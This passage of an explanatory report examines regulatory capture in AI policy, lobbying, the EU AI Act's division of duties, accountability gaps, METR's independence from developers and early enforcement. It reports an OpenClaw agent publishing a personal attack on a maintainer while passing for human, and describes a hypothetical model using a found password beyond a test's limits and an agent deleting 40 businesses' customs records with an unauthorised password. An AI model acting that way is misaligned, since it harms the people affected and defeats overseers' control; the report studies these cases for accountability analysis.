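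These numbers count how many experts mentioned a channel, not how much it changes policy. Agenda-setting happens largely in public, so outsiders can easily notice it. A private conversation with an official might affect policy more and never be mentioned.

The interviews are more useful for explaining how a channel of influence works. A former congressional staffer said companies like to argue about technical details, and compared this to debating strategy with the military, which knows all the statistics and can always produce more. A UK expert said technical debates leave out groups that have a stake in the policy but no engineers. Some companies also help pay for technical staff in Congress. The former staffer thought this expertise sometimes made offices less likely to back the most extreme kinds of regulation. That could reflect industry influence or legislators' better understanding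 of the subject.

Most interviewees did not believe that industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many worried about its influence. Only three discussed companies using rules against competitors. One of them thought developers weren't yet trying to use rules this way because they had not built successful businesses from their products. That reason no longer holds, since Anthropic had gone public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion by December 2026, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). The interviews therefore provide little evidence about what the companies have to gain now.

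### Counting capture in the news

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) tried to count how often the press reports conduct of this kind. Seven experts met weekly for over ten months to discuss news about AI regulation. From those discussions and earlier research, the team listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and bribery to exaggerating what AI can do. They then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles.

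The team drew 25 of the articles at random from a pool the experts had collected. The other 75 came from a systematic search covering three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, around the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and international AI summits in the UK, South Korea and France. The search produced 24,629 results. The team kept only articles from Reuters, narrowed them to 181 by title, and sampled 75 of those.

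Two members of the team read each article separately. They picked the same mechanisms for 21 articles, partly agreed on 44, and chose entirely different ones for the other 35. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped any label that either of them still thought the evidence did not support. For example, one reader had classed a partnership between the French developer Mistral and a German defence company as economic coercion of the German government. The team decided that coercion required an explicit threat and removed the label.

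The final count was 249 instances, and only 11 articles had none. The most common kind was attempting to shape public debate, followed by disregarding or misinterpreting existing competition, privacy, copyright and labour laws. The most frequent justification, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16% of the articles.

Much of this would not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's test. A company that breaks copyright law has not turned the law to its advantage unless it also persuades someone to change the law or not enforce it. The low initial agreement also shows how much depended on the readers' judgement, even though they later settled their differences through discussion.

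The choice of articles also made a large difference. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the experts' collection but only 3% of the Reuters articles. For the revolving door, the figures were 24% and 5%. Either the experts had collected unusually bad cases or Reuters seldom reports on routine influence, and either way the total of 249 is weak evidence of how common capture is. Birhane and colleagues say that their results cannot link any mechanism to a regulatory outcome. Their list can still help investigators decide what to look for.

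### What companies put in writing

US agencies usually have to invite written comments before they make a rule, and they publish most of what they receive. Researchers can use these comments to test a version of Wagner's idea of information capture, in which companies overwhelm an agency with technical material. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected the comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from ten federal agencies. After they removed short comments, duplicates and mass campaigns, 2,664 remained. Businesses had written 709 of these, more than any other group. The researchers used a language model to extract every source the comments cited, and checked its output against a sample they had labelled by hand.

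Businesses cited fewer sources than most other groups. In comments of the same length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly linked to websites. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of their members. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms and their associations may be dividing the work.

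About half of the business comments cited the company's own material, but this was no more common than in other groups. Just 38 organisations, 5% of the total, accounted for 55% of all self-citations, and 13 of them were civil society groups. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not been peer-reviewed, compared with 39% for universities. Tran and colleagues present the peer-review comparison as a lead for further study.

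They find little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. However, they compared comments of equal length and left out supplementary attachments, so their method would miss some of what Wagner described, such as a company overwhelming an agency with the volume of its submissions. Citations are also a poor measure of the information that a frontier developer has and others lack. A developer can describe its unpublished test results without citing anything, and an agency may have nowhere else to get them.

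The comments also don't show what officials did with them. Tran and colleagues review earlier research in which Susan Webb Yackee and others found that businesses disproportionately influenced final rules. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often mention a comment, particularly one from a well-resourced group, to protect themselves in court while rejecting the requested change.

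### Lobbying and campaign money

Spending records are useful because companies must file many of them by law. The advocacy group Public Citizen used them to estimate that the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% in 2023 and that industry had hired 85% of these lobbyists, as Wei and colleagues report. In the same year, 77% of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI were with industry.

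The companies have since spent more. tportal's *Trumpov kripto-AI car napao Anthropic, razlog je zanimljiv*, a Croatian summary of US press reports, says that Anthropic spent $910,000 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, almost three times the previous quarter's total. It also says that technology companies had put more than $100 million into super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on US elections, to support industry-friendly policy in 2026. Birhane and colleagues name the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg among the backers of this kind of spending. By contrast, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

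Companies that spend heavily to influence policy do not always get what they want. In 2025 several of the largest technology companies and Andreessen Horowitz wanted Congress to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the idea. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the proposed ban from a budget bill.

The industry then got part of what it wanted in December 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The order's main effect was to have the Justice Department challenge such laws in court. Birhane and colleagues describe it as a ban, but California's law on frontier AI took effect the following month. The industry had more influence than the Senate vote alone would suggest, but less than the order alone would.

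Spending records also omit influence that costs nothing. In 2023 Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would support candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who did not. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. If an official dropped a bill because of such an announcement, spending records would not show it.

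### Europe's AI Act and code of practice

The best evidence that companies asked for a specific change and the text then changed comes from the EU. In June 2023, *TIME* published documents in which OpenAI had told European officials that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself. Earlier drafts of the AI Act contained wording that could have put such systems in the high-risk class. The version the European Parliament approved that month left out this wording and gave their developers a separate, shorter list of duties.

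The timing is consistent with OpenAI having influenced the text, but other companies and some governments were making the same argument. The argument is also reasonable, since a general-purpose model can both write poems and screen job applicants. To show that OpenAI's request mattered, someone would need the drafters' account of why they changed the text.

Mistral's case also involves the revolving door. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became a shareholder in the company and an adviser to it, and lobbied for an exemption in the act that would have covered its models. The final act contains a narrower exemption, which frees open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose what the act calls systemic risk. The record does not show how much of this was due to O.

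The act left many details to a code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts led the drafting, and nearly a thousand people and organisations took part. The developers also had their own workshops with the experts, which gave them a better chance than most participants to explain what they could not accept, though the drafters also needed to know what was technically feasible.

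Birhane and colleagues say that each draft of the code was weaker than the one before, until the protections for human rights became optional. They base this on a commentary by three critics of the code, which does not record who asked for each change. One could test the claim by comparing the successive drafts with the companies' submissions. If the drafters repeatedly dropped what the developers had objected to and kept what only civil society groups had objected to, the case for capture would be much stronger.

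OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, but Meta refused. Meta's refusal is hard to reconcile with the idea that the whole industry got what it wanted, though a code that is too strict for Meta may still be too weak for the public.

### The charge that safety rules would keep rivals out

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said was harming startups, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Anthropic had been the only major AI company to publicly support California's transparency law before it passed. OpenAI said afterwards that it could accept the law.

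The dispute grew in September 2026. On the 9th, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules and endorsed four California bills, according to Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*. Amodei then published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asking AI companies and the government to slow development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed.

Sacks replied on 13 September in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes at length. He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier, so they can slow down without anyone's permission if their unreleased models frighten them. He suspected that the demand for rules had another purpose. He said that an agreement between competitors about how fast to move would be a cartel, and that a federal approval process could replace product liability, under which the two companies might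 owe a great deal if their models caused a serious cyberattack. He also questioned whether METR, a nonprofit evaluator, was independent of Anthropic.

Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) reports that he had made a related point in August. He said that models would have to wait for a government test, like drivers waiting for a licence, and that China would win in the meantime.

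Other writers describe the economic incentives. A Townhall column by Erick Erickson, which he says Anthropic's model Claude wrote almost entirely, points out that an audit is a fixed cost, whereas liability grows with what a product does. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, adds that open-source models may be the greatest long-term threat to Anthropic and OpenAI. Malone News compares the two companies with the large Chicago meatpackers, who supported federal inspection from 1891 because it reopened European markets to them. In 1906 they got Congress to keep paying the inspectors, while smaller packers had to meet the same requirements. The comparison is apt, but it also shows that motive alone is little help in judging a regulation, since the packers profited from inspection that the public had good reason to want.

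A fixed cost protects leading AI companies more when smaller companies also have to pay it. A $20 million audit would add 2% to the cost of training a $1 billion model, but it would double the cost of a $20 million project to adapt an existing model. A rule that applied only to the company training the $1 billion model would keep almost no one out of the market, because anyone who can afford the training can afford the audit. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed dismissed the idea of regulatory barriers for this reason.

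Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied to Sacks in 2025 that the company wanted simple rules with thresholds that protect startups. He said it had backed the California law only because Congress had failed to act. In his essay, Amodei also responds to the suggestion that the leaders should slow down by themselves. He writes that regulation would cover companies unwilling to cooperate voluntarily.

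At the end of November 2026, Amodei published a second essay with five principles for legislation. According to Hot Air, which is hostile to him, the plan would let the government block a model's release and even its training. That power would affect the leading developer first, so it would be an odd request from a company that only wanted to burden its rivals. Amodei also said that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Sacks had told the company to do roughly this, though a company can choose to delay when doing so hurts it least.

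Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to influence policy, but the evidence that they changed it is thin. California's law passed with Anthropic's support, but nobody has shown that it would have failed without that support. Amodei's plan for pacing was still a proposal at the start of December 2026, so it can't yet have harmed competition. Evidence of harm from the California law would be a fall in the number of new developers, or startups that gave up because of its cost. Sacks's post and the columns supporting it offer no such evidence, and at most describe an attempt at entry-barrier capture.

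Part of the charge does not depend on regulatory capture, because customers may lose out whenever competitors agree to limit how fast they improve their products. Amodei acknowledges the antitrust problem and wants the government to mediate the discussions or at least permit them. Government involvement could be a safeguard or a cover, depending on how much slower the companies would go than safety requires, and nobody outside them is in a good position to judge that.

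Some critics worry more about other interest groups capturing a regulator than about developers doing so. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that any interest group that wants to hold AI back could use a central agency as a chokepoint. A licensed profession, for example, could lobby for a rule requiring one of its members to review any AI output that competes with their work. Some supporters of regulation also distrust the leading developers. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls President Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules.

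### The charge that industry keeps rules weak

Other critics think the industry mainly wants less regulation, and that talk of safety can help it get that. According to Tran and colleagues' summary, Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight toward voluntary standards that favour AI companies. On this view, a company can shape regulation without having to defeat a law, by publishing its own safety policy, persuading officials to treat that policy as the model for regulation, and defining safety by tests that only developers can run. By the time a legislature acts, the strictest option it considers may be what the companies already do.

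Some of the experts interviewed in 2024 had seen signs of this. They said that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more capable, and the voluntary commitments that developers made at the White House in 2023 were setting the agenda for regulation. Wei and colleagues add that such policies can often be beneficial. In his reply to Sacks, Clark said he wanted to avoid the kind of "reactive, restrictive regulatory approach" that he thought had befallen nuclear power. This also fits the theory, because a company that expects heavy rules after an accident has a good reason to ask for light ones beforehand, whether or not it also cares about preventing the accident.

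The companies have asked for binding rules. OpenAI called for mandatory regulation in September 2026, and Anthropic wants the government to be able to stop a model. But Wei and colleagues cite press reports that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private, and OpenAI's 2022 submission to the EU is an example. Brockman's political spending also suggests weaker support for regulation, although he donates in his own right and may disagree with OpenAI's published policy.

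The charge of regulatory capture has better evidence of influence than the charge of diffuse responsibility, including lobbying records, leaked documents and election spending over several years. There is also at least one plausible case of a changed outcome, in the AI Act's treatment of general-purpose systems, but no proof that the industry caused the change. Many governments want growth and fear falling behind other countries, so they might have weakened their rules without any encouragement. In the news articles that Birhane and colleagues studied, officials who adopted the industry's framing most often talked about competitiveness. They may have learned that argument from lobbyists or already believed it.

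The evidence of a link to public harm is weaker still. No study has identified an injury that the stricter draft of the AI Act, or an earlier draft of the code of practice, would have prevented. This does not show that the weaker texts are harmless, because the duties for general-purpose models have applied only since August 2025, and the harms that most worry critics, such as gradual damage to privacy or workers' rights, would be hard to trace to a missing clause.

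### How both charges could be true

A rule can be too weak to protect the public and still work as an entry barrier. The former congressional staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed suggested that large companies may want to write their existing practices into law, so that they avoid further compliance spending while their competitors have to catch up. Suppose a leading developer already spends $50 million a year on safety testing and a rival spends $10 million. A rule requiring $50 million would cost the leader nothing extra and the rival another $40 million a year. If the risks call for $80 million of testing, the rule would also give the public too little protection.

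Critics on both sides could fairly object to such a rule. Sacks would scrap it, while Birhane and colleagues would presumably want it to be stricter and written with help from people outside the industry. A threshold that exempted small developers would address Sacks's complaint but not theirs.

The people who make these accusations can have interests of their own. Sacks co-founded Craft Ventures, a firm that invests in AI startups, and in 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked whether he had worked more days in government than his part-time status allowed, according to tportal. He and the firm said they had sold most of their AI holdings. His arguments might still be right, but Wei and colleagues warn that companies sometimes accuse others of capture because it suits them. They cite Laura Adler's study of Boston, where claims that the taxi regulator had been captured helped justify deregulating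 the market Uber wanted to enter.

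## Who answers for what among agencies, companies and evaluators

Lobbying records and public comments can show a company pressing an official to change a text, but the release of a frontier model usually involves more than one company and one official. The developer tests the model, an outside evaluator may check the tests, one agency gives advice, another receives documents, and a customer decides which tools to connect. Scholars who study such arrangements treat regulation as a network and ask who gives information to whom, who can give orders, and who must answer for the result.

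### Regulation as a network

Older accounts of regulation had two parties, a regulator that makes rules and a firm that follows them. In 2017 Kenneth Abbott, David Levi-Faur and Duncan Snidal added a third, the regulatory intermediary, such as an auditor, certifier or rating agency. Regulators use intermediaries for expertise, staff or access that they lack themselves. Intermediaries also give firms another route to influence, since a firm that wins over the auditor may never need to approach the regulator. The Gujarat pollution auditors are an example, and at Boeing the intermediaries were the firm's own employees.

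Oversight of frontier AI in the United States often involves a developer and an outside evaluator but no regulator. The Gujarat auditors had to send their readings to a state agency that could close a plant. AI evaluators mostly work by agreement with the developer, and no federal agency has to receive their reports or act on them.

The legal scholar Julia Black wrote in 2008 about "polycentric" regulation, in which several public and private bodies regulate at once and none is in overall charge. Each body needs the approval of several audiences, and what satisfies one may offend another. For example, a developer wants an evaluator to keep secrets that the public wants revealed. Answering to more audiences therefore does not necessarily make a body more accountable, because it may listen most to the one whose approval it needs most.

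The law professors Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi argued in 2012 that Congress often divides a problem among US agencies and that merging the agencies is seldom the best answer. They preferred better coordination through duties to consult, written agreements between agencies, joint rules and direction from the White House. At the time, for instance, the Environmental Protection Agency regulated greenhouse gases from cars, while the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration regulated fuel economy. The two agencies wrote their rules together because the same engine changes affected both emissions and fuel economy.

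This approach works best when each agency has some legal power of its own. CAISI could agree to pass worrying test results to the FTC, but it can't promise results that a developer won't let it collect. The SI Force might provide direction from the White House, which could close gaps between agencies but would also make them all depend on the same president.

### When overlap helps

The political scientist Martin Landau argued in 1969 that duplication in government can work like a spare braking system, which seems wasteful but is needed if the first one fails. Overlap also gives legislators rival sources of information. Someone who hears from only one evaluator cannot easily tell whether its search was thorough.

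Overlap also has drawbacks. Each body may leave a problem to the others, as in the volunteer's dilemma, and after a failure each can point to what the others should have done. Firms may also seek the most convenient overseer, as Countrywide could when it changed its banking supervisor. Frontier developers can usually choose their evaluators, though not their state attorney general.

Adding evaluators can leave the public better or worse informed, depending on who controls their reports. Suppose each evaluator has an independent 30% chance of missing a danger. With one evaluator that always publishes, there is a 30% chance that the public hears of no danger. With three that must all publish, the chance falls to 2.7%. But if the developer can choose a single report to publish from the three, there is a 66% chance that it has at least one reassuring report to choose, even if every evaluator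 is honest.

### Diffusion within and between organisations

In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) asked under what conditions nobody can be held accountable for what an AI system does, however hard people try. Their database search returned 472 academic publications, and after screening these and following up citations, they kept 15 papers. They then reanalysed 27 interviews with AI professionals (13 technical specialists, seven legal specialists and seven concerned with AI's social side). From the papers and interviews, they identified 20 conditions that undermine accountability, grouped them into nine categories, and turned each condition into a question an auditor could ask.

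Several of the conditions concern how people and organisations share work:

| Condition | Passages in the papers | Passages in the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Teams or levels within one organisation share responsibility until nobody clearly holds it | 25 | 23 |
| Responsibility falls between organisations, such as a supplier and its customer | 24 | 24 |
| AI systems train or start other AI systems, so the list of contributors keeps growing | 11 | 4 |
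| A powerful company sets the terms for others and escapes the rules itself | 9 | 4 |
| The person formally responsible has no authority to intervene | 3 | 3 |

The numbers measure how much material supports each condition, not how common the condition is. Diffusion of responsibility within organisations had about as much support as diffusion between them, and practitioners raised both nearly as often as scholars did.

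Nguyen and colleagues also looked for passages that described one category of conditions as causing or strengthening another, and kept the eight of 13 candidate links that at least three passages supported. According to these passages, every boundary between organisations adds trade secrets and missing documents, which make it harder to trace what went wrong, and gives each organisation someone else to blame. One engineer compared an AI developer that uses another company's component to Boeing blaming a supplier.

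In 20 interview passages, practitioners were unaware of the accountability standards for their work or had no contact with them, a problem the papers had missed. Writing another standard would do little to help these practitioners.

Nguyen and colleagues tested their questions on OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision. An OpenClaw agent had proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library, and published a personal attack on the volunteer maintainer who rejected it. The agent's online identity passed for human, and for over a week nobody could identify the person running it. The researchers detected 17 of their 20 conditions. The software had hundreds of contributors and no designated owner, and its licence disclaimed liability.

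The high score may reflect OpenClaw more than AI in general, since Nguyen and colleagues chose it as the most autonomous agent with public documentation. The interviews came from a broader project whose questions did not cover every condition. A single researcher coded the interviews, though the whole team reviewed the results.

The findings are also less bleak than the title. Nguyen and colleagues think an organisation can deal with diffuse responsibility internally by assigning it clearly and tracking decisions. Fixing most other conditions would require new rules, liability or incentives, which those who benefit from the present arrangement may resist. Only a few cannot be fixed, such as the inability of software to experience punishment. That inability matters mainly if the goal is to punish the software, since a legislature could make the operator liable regardless of fault.

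Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, offer a mathematical version of the pessimistic argument. They set four conditions for dividing responsibility among individuals:

- people are responsible only for outcomes they helped to cause;
- nobody's share is larger than their ability to foresee the outcome;
- at least one party has more than a trivial share;
- the shares add up to the whole.

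They prove that no division of responsibility can meet all four once AI agents are sufficiently autonomous and humans and agents influence each other in a loop. In a simplified example, if three parties contributed to an accident and none could foresee more than 30% of it, their shares come to at most 90%, and the remaining 10% belongs to nobody. Thompson noticed this shortfall in large organisations.

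The proof holds only within the model, which Tibebu and Shemtaga tested on 3,000 simulated groups. Lawmakers can also drop one of the conditions. Under joint and several liability, which Tibebu and Shemtaga mention as a precedent, a court can hold several defendants collectively liable for a harm it cannot divide, so a victim doesn't need a separate culprit for the last 10%.

### How the EU divides the duties

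The EU's AI Act is meant to establish who is responsible before anything goes wrong. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) analyses how well the Act's roles fit AI agents. The table follows that analysis, with a recruitment agent as an example.

| Role | Example | Main duties | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The company that trained the underlying model | Give information to firms that build on the model; for the most capable models, also assess and reduce systemic risks | EU AI Office |
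| Provider of a high-risk system | The firm that turns the model into a recruitment agent | Manage risks, make the system accurate and robust, and design it so that people can oversee it | National authorities, or the AI Office if the same company made the model |
| Deployer | The employer that uses the agent | Follow the instructions, appoint competent overseers, and suspend use if serious risks appear | National authorities |
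| Tool supplier | The maker of a calendar or browsing tool that the agent uses | None as a model or system provider; mainly whatever its contracts require | Mainly the other parties to those contracts |

Tool suppliers are the clearest omission from the EU AI Act. An agent's tools largely determine what damage it can do, but their suppliers often fall outside the act's main roles. The AI Office may draft voluntary model contract terms for them.

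The division of duties between system provider and deployer can also leave a gap in human oversight. The provider must build in ways to oversee the agent or tell the deployer what measures to take. The deployer must appoint capable people and follow instructions, but Gardhouse and colleagues argue that these duties do not clearly require it to set up complex oversight measures. A provider could therefore describe an excellent monitoring scheme that no deployer installs.

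The companies also need information from each other. A system provider can't explain an agent's likely failures without detailed knowledge of the model, and the act doesn't require the model provider to disclose enough. The model provider can't predict every tool and setting that customers will choose.

A firm that adapts someone else's system for a high-risk purpose becomes the provider. The original provider must then help the new one with documents and technical access, unless it clearly specified that customers should not adapt the system that way.

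A company has to report a serious incident only if it can establish a causal link between the incident and its system or model. When an accident results from a combination of a model, a tool and a customer's settings, each company may honestly doubt that its own part was the cause. National authorities must respond to a report about a high-risk system, but the Commission can decide whether to act on a report about a model.

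These conclusions come from reading legal texts, and there is little practice to compare them with. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type, so authorities and courts may read the act in ways that narrow the gaps. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest starting with a central body, such as the AI Office, that pools the information companies already have to provide. California and New York avoid some of this difficulty by placing duties on large developers instead of sorting systems by use, but their laws may not cover powerful agents that smaller companies build or run.

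### One doubtful test result

A hypothetical case illustrates how these gaps can combine in the United States. A developer tests whether a new model stays within the limits that testers set, and the model passes. An outside evaluator repeats the tests with its own methods. In four of 50 runs, the model finds a password in a file and uses it to open a system outside the exercise. The evaluator can't tell whether the model ignored its limits or the instructions were unclear, and says so in a confidential report. The developer decides that the instructions were unclear.

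CAISI tests the model too, but only for its ability to break into computers, and it advises closer monitoring. The developer sends its safety framework to a state with a law like California's, and promises in it to delay a release if tests confirm that a model ignores its limits. The developer releases the model. A freight company uses it to build a booking agent and connects the agent to the company's email and to another firm's tool for storing customers' passwords. Three months later, while trying to clear a late shipment, the agent uses a customer's password without permission and deletes the customs records of 40 businesses.

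Bovens's definition of accountability suggests three questions about each party. To whom must it explain itself? Can they question and judge it? What can they do if its explanation is poor? The table gives the answers for the months before the accident.

| Party | What it knows | Who can question it | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own tests and the evaluator's doubt, but not the freight company's tools | CAISI, by agreement; the state's attorney general, in an investigation | CAISI can only advise; the attorney general can seek penalties for breaking the law |
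| Evaluator | The four strange runs | The developer | End its access or choose another evaluator |
| CAISI | Its own results, and the evaluator's only if someone shares them | The Commerce Department and Congress | Change its leaders or budget |
| State office | The safety framework | The governor and legislature | Change its leaders, budget or powers |
| Freight company | The agent's tools and permissions | Its customers | Take their business elsewhere |
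| Tool supplier | Which passwords its tool can release | The freight company | Cancel the contract |

The evaluator's doubt and the agent's access to passwords are dangerous together, but nobody listed in the table knows about both. The attorney general has the strongest power over the developer but no reason to open an investigation. Even with the confidential report, the attorney general might have a weak case, because the developer did what its framework promised and the tests never confirmed that the model ignores its limits. CAISI could understand the report but could not delay the release. No forum had both the information and the power to impose consequences in time to prevent the accident.

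If the 40 businesses sued afterwards, their lawyers could probably obtain the report, and a judge could award damages. That prospect gives the developer some reason to be careful beforehand, though less if its contracts limit its liability. But the court might decide that every company had behaved reasonably.

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between stopping a harm, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it. The freight company could stop the agent, and whoever held backups could restore the records. The developer may be best able to pay compensation, and it could have prevented similar accidents at all its customers by running the four tests again with clearer instructions. A law can assign these tasks to different parties, as long as each party knows its task and can get the information to do it.

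If the same case arose in the EU and the model was among the most capable, the AI Office could demand the evaluator's report and have the Commission restrict the model. But a freight-booking agent might not count as high-risk, in which case no national authority would routinely check its tools.

### METR's ties to Anthropic

The invented evaluator answered only to the developer, so its independence mattered a great deal. Questions have also come up about the independence of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit. Anthropic has begun to give METR's staff access like that of its own employees. David Sacks called METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", according to Townhall. Sacks was referring to ties of money and people, but METR also depends on developers for access.

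METR relies on donations, and its founder, Beth Barnes, has written that it has not accepted payment from frontier developers for running evaluations. Its donation page also rules out gifts made by employees of those companies or at their direction. According to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR*, METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised $71 million in six months. Its donors include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and groups connected with effective altruism, a charitable movement in which concern about AI risk is common.

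Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* summarises a post by the writer Kevin Bass about Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who put a stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit in 2025. Bass claimed that this wealth indirectly helps to fund the evaluator METR, through Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving. Protos had not verified the claim. Coefficient Giving's chief executive wrote that the shares had not literally gone to the organisation. Good Ventures' latest tax filing doesn't name Anthropic, but it doesn't itemise private investments either. Moskovitz says he gets no personal benefit from the shares.

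Even if the claim is true, its importance depends on the amounts. Suppose a foundation has 40% of its wealth in a developer's shares and provides a quarter of an evaluator's budget. If the shares lost half their value and the foundation cut all its grants in proportion to its losses, the evaluator would lose 5% of its budget, which is a fairly weak reason to protect the developer. A donor who expected favourable reports and threatened to withdraw the whole grant would be a much bigger problem, but Protos' account doesn't show that anyone did this.

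The staff ties between METR and AI developers are easier to establish. According to El Destape, METR employs former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Barnes worked at the last two. Barnes says METR has to compete with developers for the people it needs. METR's pay may make leaving less attractive. Gardhouse and colleagues put its pay for technical roles at $200,000 to $340,000, compared with $241,000 to $422,000, before shares, for senior technical experts at leading AI companies' European offices. Senior technical staff at the EU AI Office earn $52,000 to $109,000, so they would usually gain more from a developer's offer than METR researchers would.

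METR's dependence on access is probably the strongest of these ties. Developers provide it with models and free tokens, the units in which they charge for use. METR could replace a lost donor, but only Anthropic can let it examine Anthropic's unreleased models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR may be financially independent of Anthropic, but any evaluator of unreleased models depends on the developer operationally to some extent.

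METR says that it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. Readers can then take those conflicts into account, but METR still decides what counts as one. In February, METR (2026) described its confidentiality policy, which sorts information about funding and relationships with developers into six levels, from public to tightly restricted. Outsiders may therefore be unable to identify all of METR's ties.

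### What METR has published about developers

METR's reports give some evidence of how it behaves despite these ties. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI systems automating research. It released both its original review and a version updated for changes it expected Anthropic to make, and explained the differences. Letting readers compare the two makes it harder to soften a review unnoticed. METR has also published a report on the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

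For the November 2026 assessment of Anthropic's research, METR's staff studied internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been a year earlier. The finding was awkward for Anthropic because its chief executive had just called for a slower pace.

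Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Anthropic said the cuts would prevent other developers from speeding up. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check.

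METR's openness about the cuts counts in its favour, but its finding is weaker evidence of independence than it may seem. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and news that its research had doubled in speed could attract investors as well as alarm them. A report that the company disputed, or that delayed a profitable release, would be a better test of METR's independence.

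### What a tie can and cannot show

A tie between organisations shows that influence was possible, but not whether it occurred or in which direction. People who worry about AI risk may have joined Anthropic, METR and the foundations that support safety research because they already agreed with one another. Their organisations would then reach similar conclusions without pressure from any donor or employer. Shared beliefs can still lead an evaluator to overlook things, as in cultural capture, but banning certain donations would not change those beliefs.

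One way to test whether the ties matter is to compare METR's judgements of Anthropic with its judgements of OpenAI, and both with those of evaluators that have different donors and staff. If METR were lenient only towards Anthropic, Sacks's charge would be much stronger. If it were equally lenient towards both, dependence on access would be a more likely explanation than Anthropic's investors. The comparison needs several evaluators with similar access. This may become possible, since OpenAI signed agreements in November with four outside assessors, including METR, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

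Some ties also help oversight. An employee who knows and trusts an evaluator may mention a problem that isn't in any official document. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a reposted CNBC report, says that OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn of 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. An evaluator with no personal ties to a developer's staff would look more independent but might learn less.

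Two sources can lack independence even without a financial tie between them. METR works with the UK AI Security Institute, gives technical help to the EU AI Office, and belongs to a consortium that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology set up. It had only about 30 staff when Gardhouse and colleagues wrote. If British, European and American officials all relied on METR's view of a model, their agreement would carry little more weight than METR's report alone, and one mistake by its small team could mislead them all.

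## Routine enforcement of frontier AI rules

An evaluator's warning has little effect unless a body with legal power learns of it and acts. In 2026 two governments began enforcing laws written for the most capable AI models. California's took effect in January, and the European Commission gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models in August. By early December neither had announced a fine under these laws, which could mean developers were complying or the regulators were weak, slow or lenient.

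### What California's SB 53 requires

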